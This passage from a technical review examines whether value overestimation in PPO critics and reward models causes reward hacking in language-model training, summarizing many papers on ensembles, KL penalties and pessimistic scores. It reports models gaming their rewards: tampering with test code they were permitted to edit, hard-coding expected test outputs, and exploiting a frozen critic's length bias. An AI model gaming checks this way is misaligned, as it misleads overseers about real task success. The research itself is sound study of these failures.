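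Longer tasks move the crossover to larger batches. Pendulum is a simple control task in which a motor swings up a pole. With α = 0.1, GRPO began to outperform PPO on Pendulum at a batch size of 4 when an episode lasted 5 steps, at 256 when it lasted 25 and at 65,536 when it lasted 200. On HalfCheetah with 200 steps, GRPO matched heavily bootstrapped PPO but never outperformed either of the more lightly bootstrapped versions. GRPO's gradient is noisier in long episodes because the single reward at the end is shared across more actions. In a separate control experiment, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, at every batch size.

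In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues measured alignment directly, using an estimate of the true gradient from about two million episodes. On HalfCheetah, every version of PPO had lower alignment than GRPO, and the heavily bootstrapped version lost more alignment as training went on. These episodes have a fixed length, so a uniform error in the critic would change the estimate for every action at a given step by the same amount and would not affect alignment. The loss must therefore come from errors that differ between states. Such errors lower alignment whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low, so the measurements don't show whether the critic overestimates.

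They did not test a minimum over critics, but their results narrow down where it could matter for PPO. With λ close to 1, there is little bias to correct. With a lower λ and small batches, the critic helps more by reducing noise than it hurts by adding bias, and a minimum risks adding noise. The remaining case is heavy bootstrapping with large batches, where a minimum could help if the critic's harmful errors were mostly overestimates. In the mathematics runs, though, raising α recovered the lost performance without a second critic.

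### Do recent papers measure the direction of the error?

Several 2026 papers aim to make critics more accurate and report their critics' accuracy, but the measures they usually use can't show whether a critic's estimates are too high or too low.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, report explained variance:

1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R)

Adding 0.3 to every estimate V leaves this number unchanged, because adding a constant doesn't change a variance. The paper's main idea is to give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer or the policy's other attempts at the same problem. With Monte Carlo advantages, this can't bias the expected gradient as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token in question. This critic explained more variance than an ordinary one in every environment tested and led to higher rewards.

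They also offer a remedy for poor critics that works without any assumption about the direction of their errors. Their method, TETHER, uses the baseline

(1 − ρ) × average reward of the other responses + ρ × V

and starts at ρ = 0. After each batch it moves ρ towards the value that would have predicted the returns best. If the critic is too high or too low by e, the baseline is off by only ρe on average, so the mixture reduces errors in both directions. A minimum corrects only upward errors and makes downward ones worse. On Sudoku puzzles, where the ordinary critic led to lower rewards than the group average, TETHER made up much of the difference.

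Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 for most of their experiments, but in one comparison a policy λ of about 0.9999 clearly improved rewards over two seeds. They chose this λ so that the final reward keeps 40 per cent of its weight over 8,192 tokens. By the earlier derivation, lowering all values by 0.1 would still favour stopping at once over writing 8,192 more tokens, by 0.06. Even a λ this close to 1 can therefore let value errors affect the length of very long responses.

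In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for overestimation. They cut off responses at various points, had the policy finish each one several times, and used the average reward as the true value. Comparing these values with the critic's estimates would give the average signed error, but the paper reports only the mean squared error, which doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, and results varied widely between seeds. On the training distribution, a typical mean squared error was 0.067, which corresponds to an error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average bias can't be larger than that, but it could still be substantial in either direction.

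Their alternative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, which lowered the squared error to 0.053. The researchers also asked each critic to pick the best of eight possible next segments. The ordinary critic was right 20 per cent of the time and the reasoning critic 33 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random choice. A system that selected text by the ordinary critic's highest estimate would therefore often select the wrong segment. PPO doesn't select text this way, and even this weak critic did no visible harm when used as a baseline. Across six mathematics benchmarks, VC-PPO averaged 50.4 per cent, GRPO 50.2 and PPO with the reasoning critic 51.9.

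*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) plots the critic's estimate for each prompt against the average return of fresh responses from the same policy. The two rose together, as a baseline requires, but the paper doesn't report the average gap between them. It also shows that advantages were below −1 on long failed responses to easy prompts. The reward for these responses was −1, so the critic must have expected a positive return. This isn't evidence of overestimation, because even an unbiased critic's estimates will look too high if only failures are examined.

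The paper's training data suggest that critics can also underestimate returns. Only 5 per cent of responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct under the initial policy, compared with 62 per cent after 1,600 training steps. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average return of such responses rose from −0.90 to 0.24. A critic trained only on the initial policy would underestimate the later average by more than 1 if it kept predicting the old one. Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained their critic on responses from policies of different strengths. This critic predicted returns better early in training, and the final benchmark average was 80.8 per cent, compared with 79.9 per cent with a critic pretrained on the initial policy alone. However, it was also pretrained on five times as many responses, so the variety of policies may not explain the whole difference.

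The complete method beat a modern GRPO variant at every size tested, from 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. At the largest size, it averaged 87.3 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 per cent for the GRPO variant. Each update took 27 to 40 per cent longer.

Researchers could determine whether a critic overestimates or underestimates from data that every PPO run produces. At λ = 1, before any normalization, a token's advantage is its return minus the critic's estimate. The average advantage over fresh responses is therefore positive if the critic's estimates are too low and negative if they are too high. Researchers would also need to break this average down by token position and response length, because errors can cancel in the overall average. The critic's estimates in the VC-PPO study were too low mainly at the start of responses, whereas a critic that lags behind an improving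 policy should give estimates that are too low mainly on long responses.

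## Does value overestimation cause reward hacking in text?

Reward hacking raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. An inflated value estimate can cause reward hacking only if the policy gets more proxy reward by following that estimate. The answer therefore depends on which number is too high and what it is supposed to predict.

### Errors in the critic, the reward model and the verifier

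A language model's training can go wrong in three places that are easy to confuse.

| Component | Example of an error | What reveals it | Can a lower estimate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | It predicts 0.9 for an unfinished solution that goes on to earn 0 | Monte Carlo returns | Yes, if its harmful errors are overestimates |
| Reward model | It scores a confident wrong answer above a plain correct one | Human judgements of the same responses | Yes, if the lower estimate replaces the score itself |
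| Verifier | It correctly reports that a program passed the tests, but the program doesn't solve the problem | A check against what the designers wanted | No |

A critic's error alone does not fit the definition of reward hacking. If PPO reinforces a passage because the critic overrates it, the finished responses receive less reward than the critic predicted, so the error hurts the proxy reward as well as the true reward. Developers would see the score stagnate or fall, whereas in reward hacking it looks good. There is also little evidence that PPO critics overestimate, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment the mean of two critics worked better than the minimum.

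With a faulty verifier, perfectly accurate values favour hacking. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to a program that passes five listed tests and 0 to any other. The policy can attempt a real solution, which works 30 per cent of the time, or write a program that only stores the five expected outputs, which passes 95 per cent of the time but never solves the problem.

| | Real attempt | Stored outputs |
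|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Exact value of the verifier's reward | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Estimate from 100 tries, minus two standard errors | 0.21 | 0.91 |

The pessimistic estimates in the last row make the problem slightly worse. The result of the hack is more predictable, so it gets a smaller penalty, and the gap widens from 0.65 to 0.70. A KL penalty could still discourage the stored outputs if the reference model rarely writes such programs, but it would do so by restricting the policy, since the value estimate contains no error to correct.

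In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that if every stochastic policy is available, a proxy can meet this condition only if it or the true reward is constant. The definition compares actual expected returns rather than estimates, so better value estimates can't make a hackable proxy safe.

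Language models also hack rewards when trained without a critic that could overestimate value. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used GRPO to train two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems. They gave the models permission to change the code that tested their solutions, but didn't prompt them to use it. After some failed attempts to tamper with the tests, both models spent a while trying to solve the problems, then returned to tampering with more success. This pattern held across five random seeds, but it depended on how much reward the models earned from legitimate solutions. One model kept solving easier problems legitimately, and both returned to tampering sooner when Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that counted in each update.

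The direction of a verifier's error still matters, because accepting wrong answers gives the policy something to exploit, while rejecting right answers mostly withholds reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this on tasks whose true reward is known exactly, using seven verifiers, each degraded at one stage. The sign of a verifier's error, together with a measure of its selection error, predicted which of four outcomes a training run would have. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training on a fixed, imperfect verifier raises the reward from that verifier while lowering correctness. The same thing happened in a language model, and using audits to correct the errors in the reward reversed it.

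### Reward models as one-step value estimates

The case for a link with overestimation is much stronger for reward models. When a whole response counts as one action, its action value is its true reward, and a reward model's score estimates that value. Training selects for the responses with the highest scores, and those scores are high partly because of errors in the estimate.

Suppose the true quality of responses and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of ten responses then has an average score of 2.18, of which 1.09 is quality and 1.09 is error. For the best of 4,096, the score is 5.13, again split equally. The overestimation grows with selection, but so does the quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal errors. Each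 additional point of score brings, on average, this much true reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

This fraction is always positive, so selecting independent noise makes the score misleading but can't by itself make the true reward fall.

Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that the true reward does fall. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimized GPT-3-type policies against the proxies. They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

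If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the judge's average score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The true reward returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000 responses, about 10 nats.

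The decline also occurs with best-of-n, which has no critic, so it can't require one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Those experiments used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

The size of the decline depended mainly on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More preference data gave better results, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had a similar gap between proxy and judge scores. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

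They attribute the decline to *extremal* errors, which appear when optimization moves the policy away from the responses the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep raising its score for length after extra length stops helping. Offline critics make similar errors on actions missing from their training data. Developers can correct the proxy by collecting new preferences on the policy's latest responses. If the fitted curve's constants stay the same in every round, the curve predicts that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final true reward, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

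The amount of preference data also limits how much true reward any method can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. At K = 2, the gain can't exceed 2σ no matter how many comparisons people make. To benefit from a larger K, developers need exponentially more data.

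With a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the highest true reward rose roughly in line with √(ln M) as M grew from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws based on noisy evidence, which is the situation where the optimizer's curse arises. But for the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fit the data almost as well as one in √(ln M), so the fit alone can't establish the mechanism.

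### When a KL penalty can't contain the errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined whether a KL penalty protects against a reward model's errors. They write the score as the true reward plus an error. The errors are *heavy-tailed* if large ones become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, or formally if

e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, with almost no gain in true reward. Such a policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but very occasionally writes a response whose score is a huge overestimate.

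Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. A policy that writes responses with errors above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases raises the average score by about 15, because those errors average 1,500, and its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If it instead writes responses with errors above 100,000 in 0.01 per cent of cases, the gain is again about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages exploiting extreme errors when tails are light, but hardly does so when they are heavy enough. The theorem only shows that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that training is more likely to produce other policies.

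They found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found none worth exploiting. Writing the best one in 1 per cent of cases would have increased the KL divergence from the original model by 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, rules out this particular failure.

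In Kwa and colleagues' theory, if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. They suggest that the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors were not independent of quality, and responses with large positive errors tended to be bad.

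A small example shows how this produces a peak. Suppose 99 per cent of responses are ordinary. Their true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other 1 per cent are strange. Their true quality is −1, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 3. A system keeps only responses that score above a threshold.

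| Threshold | Strange responses among those kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.15 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 94% | −0.68 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | −0.99 |

Before selection, the scores are unbiased for both kinds of response, and all errors have light tails. But harder selection makes the result worse than random choice, because only strange responses score high enough to be selected. In this case, selected overestimates do cause reward hacking. Penalizing uncertain scores would help if a signal, such as disagreement in an ensemble of reward models, identified the strange responses.

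Experiments with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, give the same kind of evidence in text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weaker grader, which agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 76 to 82 per cent of judgements, with a stronger one, which agreed on 92 per cent. When policies trained on medical and science questions with the weaker grader, the reward from that grader rose sharply, while the reward from the panel rose much less and levelled off. With the stronger grader, both rewards rose together. The stronger grader was still wrong about 15 to 28 per cent of the criteria it newly credited, but this share did not grow during training. Grading errors were therefore not enough to cause hacking, which became serious only when the policy could find more and more of them.

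### Using a frozen critic as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether value overestimation causes reward hacking in text, because it uses a critic's estimate as the reward. An error in the estimate is then an error in the proxy reward, which the policy can exploit to get more reward.

Li and colleagues call their method RFPO, for reward-free policy optimization. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with ordinary PPO, using a verifier and Monte Carlo targets for the critic. After 800 steps and 563,200 checked responses, they froze the critic. Its estimate at the last token approximates the probability that the response is correct, and the critic scored a random correct response above a random incorrect one about 96 per cent of the time. They then continued training the policy on the critic's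 estimates alone, without a verifier or KL penalty.

The critic gave longer responses lower scores. Long responses were wrong more often, but scores also fell with length among responses to the same problem with the same outcome (correlation −0.43). Correct responses scored 0.92 on average if they were among the shortest and 0.61 if they were among the longest that finished before the limit. Both averages are below the true value of 1, so the critic underestimated both groups. A policy could still gain 0.31 in score by shortening a long correct response. Hacking therefore requires only that the errors differ between responses, even if some are underestimates.

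When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73 per cent within 100 steps. The average score exceeded true accuracy on the training problems by 0.19 at the start and by 0.70 at the end. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen by 17 points by step 100 and by 32 points by step 230. Overestimation grew as accuracy fell because the policy moved towards responses that the frozen critic overrated, and no later return corrected the critic's error. These results come from a single run with an earlier policy and critic and a limit of 8,192 tokens. A later run with the final policy and critic and a limit of 5,120 tokens also failed, with responses shortening by 35 per cent in 87 steps.

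Li and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the length bias from the score. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026. The starting policy scored 21.2 per cent, and PPO with a verifier peaked at 25.0 per cent and ended at 21.7 per cent. The runs lasted 87 to 378 steps, and the last row averages three of them.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
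| Raw score | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Score with a weak length correction | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Score with a moderate correction | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Score with the full correction | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| Corrected score, turned into 0 or 1 by a threshold | 25.7% | 21.2% | −2% to −7% |

The full correction gave the highest peak accuracy and the lowest final accuracy. During this run, the number of times a response stated its answer rose from 1.8 to 67.9, and the share of responses that never finished their reasoning rose from 25 to 91 per cent. The average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true accuracy on the training problems throughout, so anyone watching only that average would have concluded that the critic was sound.

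The run shows that hacking can occur even when the critic does not overestimate values on average, but the reward was probably inflated by the end. The policy received the corrected score, which was up to about 0.13 higher than the raw score for the longest responses. By step 250 the average response was 5,107 tokens long, close to the limit, so most responses must have received nearly the full addition. The raw score was also 0.05 too high by then, so the reward was probably about 0.18 above the training accuracy. In samples of responses, training accuracy was 43 per cent at the start, 53 per cent when held-out accuracy peaked and 50 per cent at step 250, so the loss appeared mainly on held-out problems.

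The average error is a poor warning sign, because only errors that differ between responses change PPO's expected gradient, and those errors can average zero. A version of the fully corrected run with group-relative advantages, as in GRPO, still fell from a peak of 28.3 per cent to 15.8 per cent by the end, so using the critic as a baseline did not cause the failure.

Thresholding slowed the exploitation of the critic because it removes most of the reward for small differences in score. RFPO's final rule gives 1 if the corrected score exceeds 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. The short and long correct responses, which scored 0.92 and 0.61, would both receive 1 even before the correction, so the policy gains nothing by shortening the long one. It can still gain by pushing wrong responses over the threshold. The share of responses that received 1 began at most 1 point above the true accuracy and was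 4.5 to 5.4 points above it by step 300. The threshold also needed the length correction, without which responses shortened by 20 per cent in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

This remedy raises the reward for a correct response from 0.61 to 1 without taking uncertainty into account, so it is not pessimism. Li and colleagues did not test taking the minimum of several critics. If all the critics had learned the same length bias from the same responses, the minimum would still have had that bias.

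A frozen critic can also misjudge nearly every response in an unfamiliar setting. When Li and colleagues limited training responses to 1,024 tokens, only 0.7 per cent of them finished. From the first step, the critic's average score was about 0.4 above the true accuracy. Accuracy on the truncated training responses rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, but held-out accuracy at full length fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent.

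The way a system combines scores can make their errors easier to exploit. *Process reward models* score each step of a solution, and the value of a step is often the sum of the scores that follow. Ten empty steps scored 0.3 each then total 3.0, more than the 2.7 for three good steps scored 0.9 each. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained with such sums learned to write more steps that merely discussed the problem. The paper proposes using the lowest step score instead, which is 0.3 for the empty steps and 0.9 for the good ones. A minimum over separate critics might reduce scoring errors, but this minimum does not, because it compares steps of one response, all scored by the same model.

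### Do two critics protect control agents?

Standard robot control algorithms already keep value estimates low, so they offer a simple check on whether overestimation causes reward hacking. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested Double DQN and TD3, which takes the minimum of two critics' estimates, on tasks with flawed rewards. In one grid game, diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to +10. In another task, a simulated robot arm is supposed to reach a target, but it earns a bonus of 50 if its tip stays in a small region for 15 steps. Altered versions of Ant and HalfCheetah add bonuses that imitate the effect of faulty sensors.

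Double DQN hacked the rewards in four grid games and TD3 did so in three control tasks, with ten random seeds each. The bonuses were real parts of the observed reward, so the critics valued them correctly. Once TD3 has collected a bonus often enough, its two critics give it similar values, and taking the minimum barely lowers the estimate. Opryshko and colleagues didn't run TD3 without the minimum, so their results show that taking the minimum doesn't prevent hacking, but not whether it delays the discovery of a hack.

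Their own method, MCVL, filters the data instead of lowering the values. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains one with the experience and one without it. It compares the copies' behaviour using its current reward model and critic, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it has the lower predicted return. In all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. It needs some initial data without hacks, and it can't reject a hack that its reward model already scores highly.

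Opryshko and colleagues also trained agents without the filter, using the predictions of a reward model that they had frozen after the initial data. These agents matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one Ant run, however, the policy exploited errors in the reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. That agent also used TD3's minimum, but both critics learned from the same faulty reward model, so the lower estimate contained its errors too.

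## Do pessimistic reward models prevent reward hacking?

Lowering value estimates can't correct a faulty reward, so since 2023 researchers have applied the same remedies to the reward model. In most published experiments, pessimistic scores reduced reward hacking, and in a few they stopped it. Pessimistic scores help least when all the reward models make the same mistake, and several newer methods are designed to handle that case without an ensemble.

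### From several critics to several reward models

TD3 uses the minimum of two critics in a bootstrapped target. In an ensemble of reward models, each model scores the finished response, and a combined score replaces R(x, y), either as the reward for PPO or as the score best-of-n uses to pick a response. Reward models don't bootstrap from one another, so an inflated score can't spread between them that way, but no later return corrects it either.

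Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ:

mean = (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k

worst case = min(R₁, …, Rₖ)

uncertainty-weighted score = mean − w × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the k scores from their mean, and w sets the degree of pessimism. The mean is not pessimistic, because one member's large overestimate can raise it.

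Suppose four reward models score two answers to "What is 17 × 6?" One answer is "102", and the other reaches 112 in five confident steps.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "102" | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Five steps, ending in 112 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 1.30 | −0.8 | 1.49 |

The mean selects the wrong answer, while the minimum selects the right one because Model 4 penalized the arithmetic error. The uncertainty-weighted score also selects the right answer if w is above 0.17. But if Model 4 had also given the long answer a high score, such as 1.9, all three rules would have selected it. If the long answer had been correct and Model 4's low score wrong, the minimum would have discarded the better answer.

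Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on the same scale. Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt doesn't change its predicted preferences. If Model 2's scores for this prompt were 3 points lower, they would be the lowest for both answers (−1.8 and −1.2), and the minimum would pick 112 based only on Model 2's scores. The mean would rank the answers as before. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

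### What the first ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgement. Because people often disagree about which response is better, they also made a second version of the training data with 25 per cent of the labels flipped. Each ensemble contained five reward models of the same size (7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters), fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. The five differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

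The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With clean labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models achieved a final true reward up to about 30 per cent higher than the average for single models. With noisy labels, it was up to about 75 per cent higher. Selecting responses by the ensemble's mean score still led to a fall in true reward at high n with noisy labels, but selecting by the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted score did not.

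Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced the decline in true reward but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without notably hurting performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, and the final policy was considerably worse.

The pessimistic score penalized uncertainty, which kept the policy away from responses to which the reward models gave different scores. During PPO training with noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean score, but only by about 20 per cent when it maximized the uncertainty-weighted score. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough, and larger reward models or more data brought separate gains.

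These experiments can't detect every kind of hacking. The stand-in for true reward also supplied the labels used to train the proxies. If it overrated long answers, the proxies would learn to overrate them too, and a policy that exploited this would appear to improve.

### Errors that come from pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

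The 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining seed also gave its picks higher scores than the other models did. Part of the selection excess therefore came from shared pretraining, and fine-tuning with a new seed did not remove it. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with two PPO critics that started from the same checkpoint and gave almost identical estimates.

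An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds should therefore protect better than one of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, the kind Coste and colleagues used. The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the best-of-n summary to one from the starting policy. The ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Reward model, 3 billion parameters per member | Win rate |
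|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the reward models' scores was usually the best rule or close to it. Taking the minimum score was worse overall, although conservative rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on this task.

Under PPO, the larger judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with pretraining ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those data showed more hacking, so the larger judge's scores probably understated it.

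The researchers then identified five hacks that pretraining ensembles did not prevent. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the posts. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. In each case, the individual reward models encouraged the same change as the ensemble.

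Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the reward hacking that remains with ensembles to how the ensembles generalize. The members disagree about responses that are hard to classify, but they can all confidently extrapolate the same pattern to responses far from the training data. Training moves the policy towards those distant responses because they score well. Pretraining ensembles also take a lot of compute, since each member needs its own pretraining run.

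### Why no rule for combining scores removes a shared error

Suppose model i's score is

Rᵢ = q + s + uᵢ

where q is the true quality of the response, s is an error that all the models share and uᵢ is model i's own error. The mean, the median and the minimum all rise by s when every score rises by s. The variance doesn't change, so the uncertainty-weighted score rises by s as well. Each rule passes the shared error on in full.

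*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no rule for combining an ensemble's scores can detect an error shared by every model from the scores alone. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount h and every model's error were lower by h, the scores would be the same. Scores of 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.9 could come from an excellent answer and small errors, or from a poor answer and a large shared error. Telling these apart requires either an assumption about the errors or evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a verifier or new human judgements.

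Errors are usually only partly shared. If each of J models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each model's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ = 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.60σ² for five models and never falls below 0.50σ². Averaging a thousand such models therefore reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent ones. Four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, based on the correlations Afrin and Shihab estimated. The disagreement between models shrinks as ρ rises, so a group with highly correlated errors can look more trustworthy than one whose errors would cancel.

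They also compared six rules for selecting solutions to school mathematics problems, where checking the answer gives the true reward. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct solution on 10.0 per cent of the 120 test problems, compared with 10.8 per cent for the minimum score and 7.5 per cent for the best single reward model. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7 per cent. No rule clearly beat the mean, but only 3 per cent of the language model's solutions were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

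The 2023 ensemble results also seem less likely to hold for larger policies. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of four reward models. Reward hacking continued whether they used the minimum score or the uncertainty-weighted score. Coste and colleagues had shown that pessimism can remove the damage from errors on which small models disagree, but larger or longer-trained policies can still exploit errors that the models share.

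### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five separate reward models need five times the memory and computing of one. *UMM-RM* describes several ways to save on this.

- One transformer can carry several output heads, each with its own score.
- Each member can have its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable matrices added to a frozen model. Research cited in *UMM-RM* (2025) found such ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.
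- Averaging the weights of several trained models leaves a single model to run. It can be more robust than its parts, but there is no longer any disagreement to penalize.

A *Bayesian last layer* estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It treats the weights of the final layer as uncertain and calculates a mean and a variance for each response's reward. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), this takes one forward pass through the model and one multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features entering the layer. At d = 4,096, the matrix step takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a forward pass through a model with billions of parameters.

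But the variance captures only uncertainty in the final layer. If the rest of the network represents a confident wrong answer in the same way as a confident right one, no final layer can separate them, and the variance will be the same for both. Output heads on a shared transformer have the same weakness.

Another approach detects unfamiliar responses directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts random network distillation, a technique originally used for exploration, to best-of-n. One network learns to predict another's output on familiar data, and a large prediction error marks an input as unfamiliar. In exploration, the agent gets a bonus for such inputs, but this method lowers their scores. In the paper's analysis, the caution score flagged responses that had earned high rewards through spurious patterns.

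### Deriving the rules from a distribution over rewards

How much should a given amount of uncertainty lower the score? Hahami and colleagues start from a whole distribution p of possible rewards for a response, such as the scores of an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

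effective reward = −β ln E[exp(−R/β)]

with the average taken over p. The calculation gives low rewards extra weight, and a smaller β makes the adversary stronger. As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean of the scores. As β approaches 0, it approaches their minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the uncertainty-weighted score with w = 1/(2β).

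The next table applies this to the four scores for each answer to 17 × 6.

| β | "102" | Answer ending in 112 | Answer ending in 112, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
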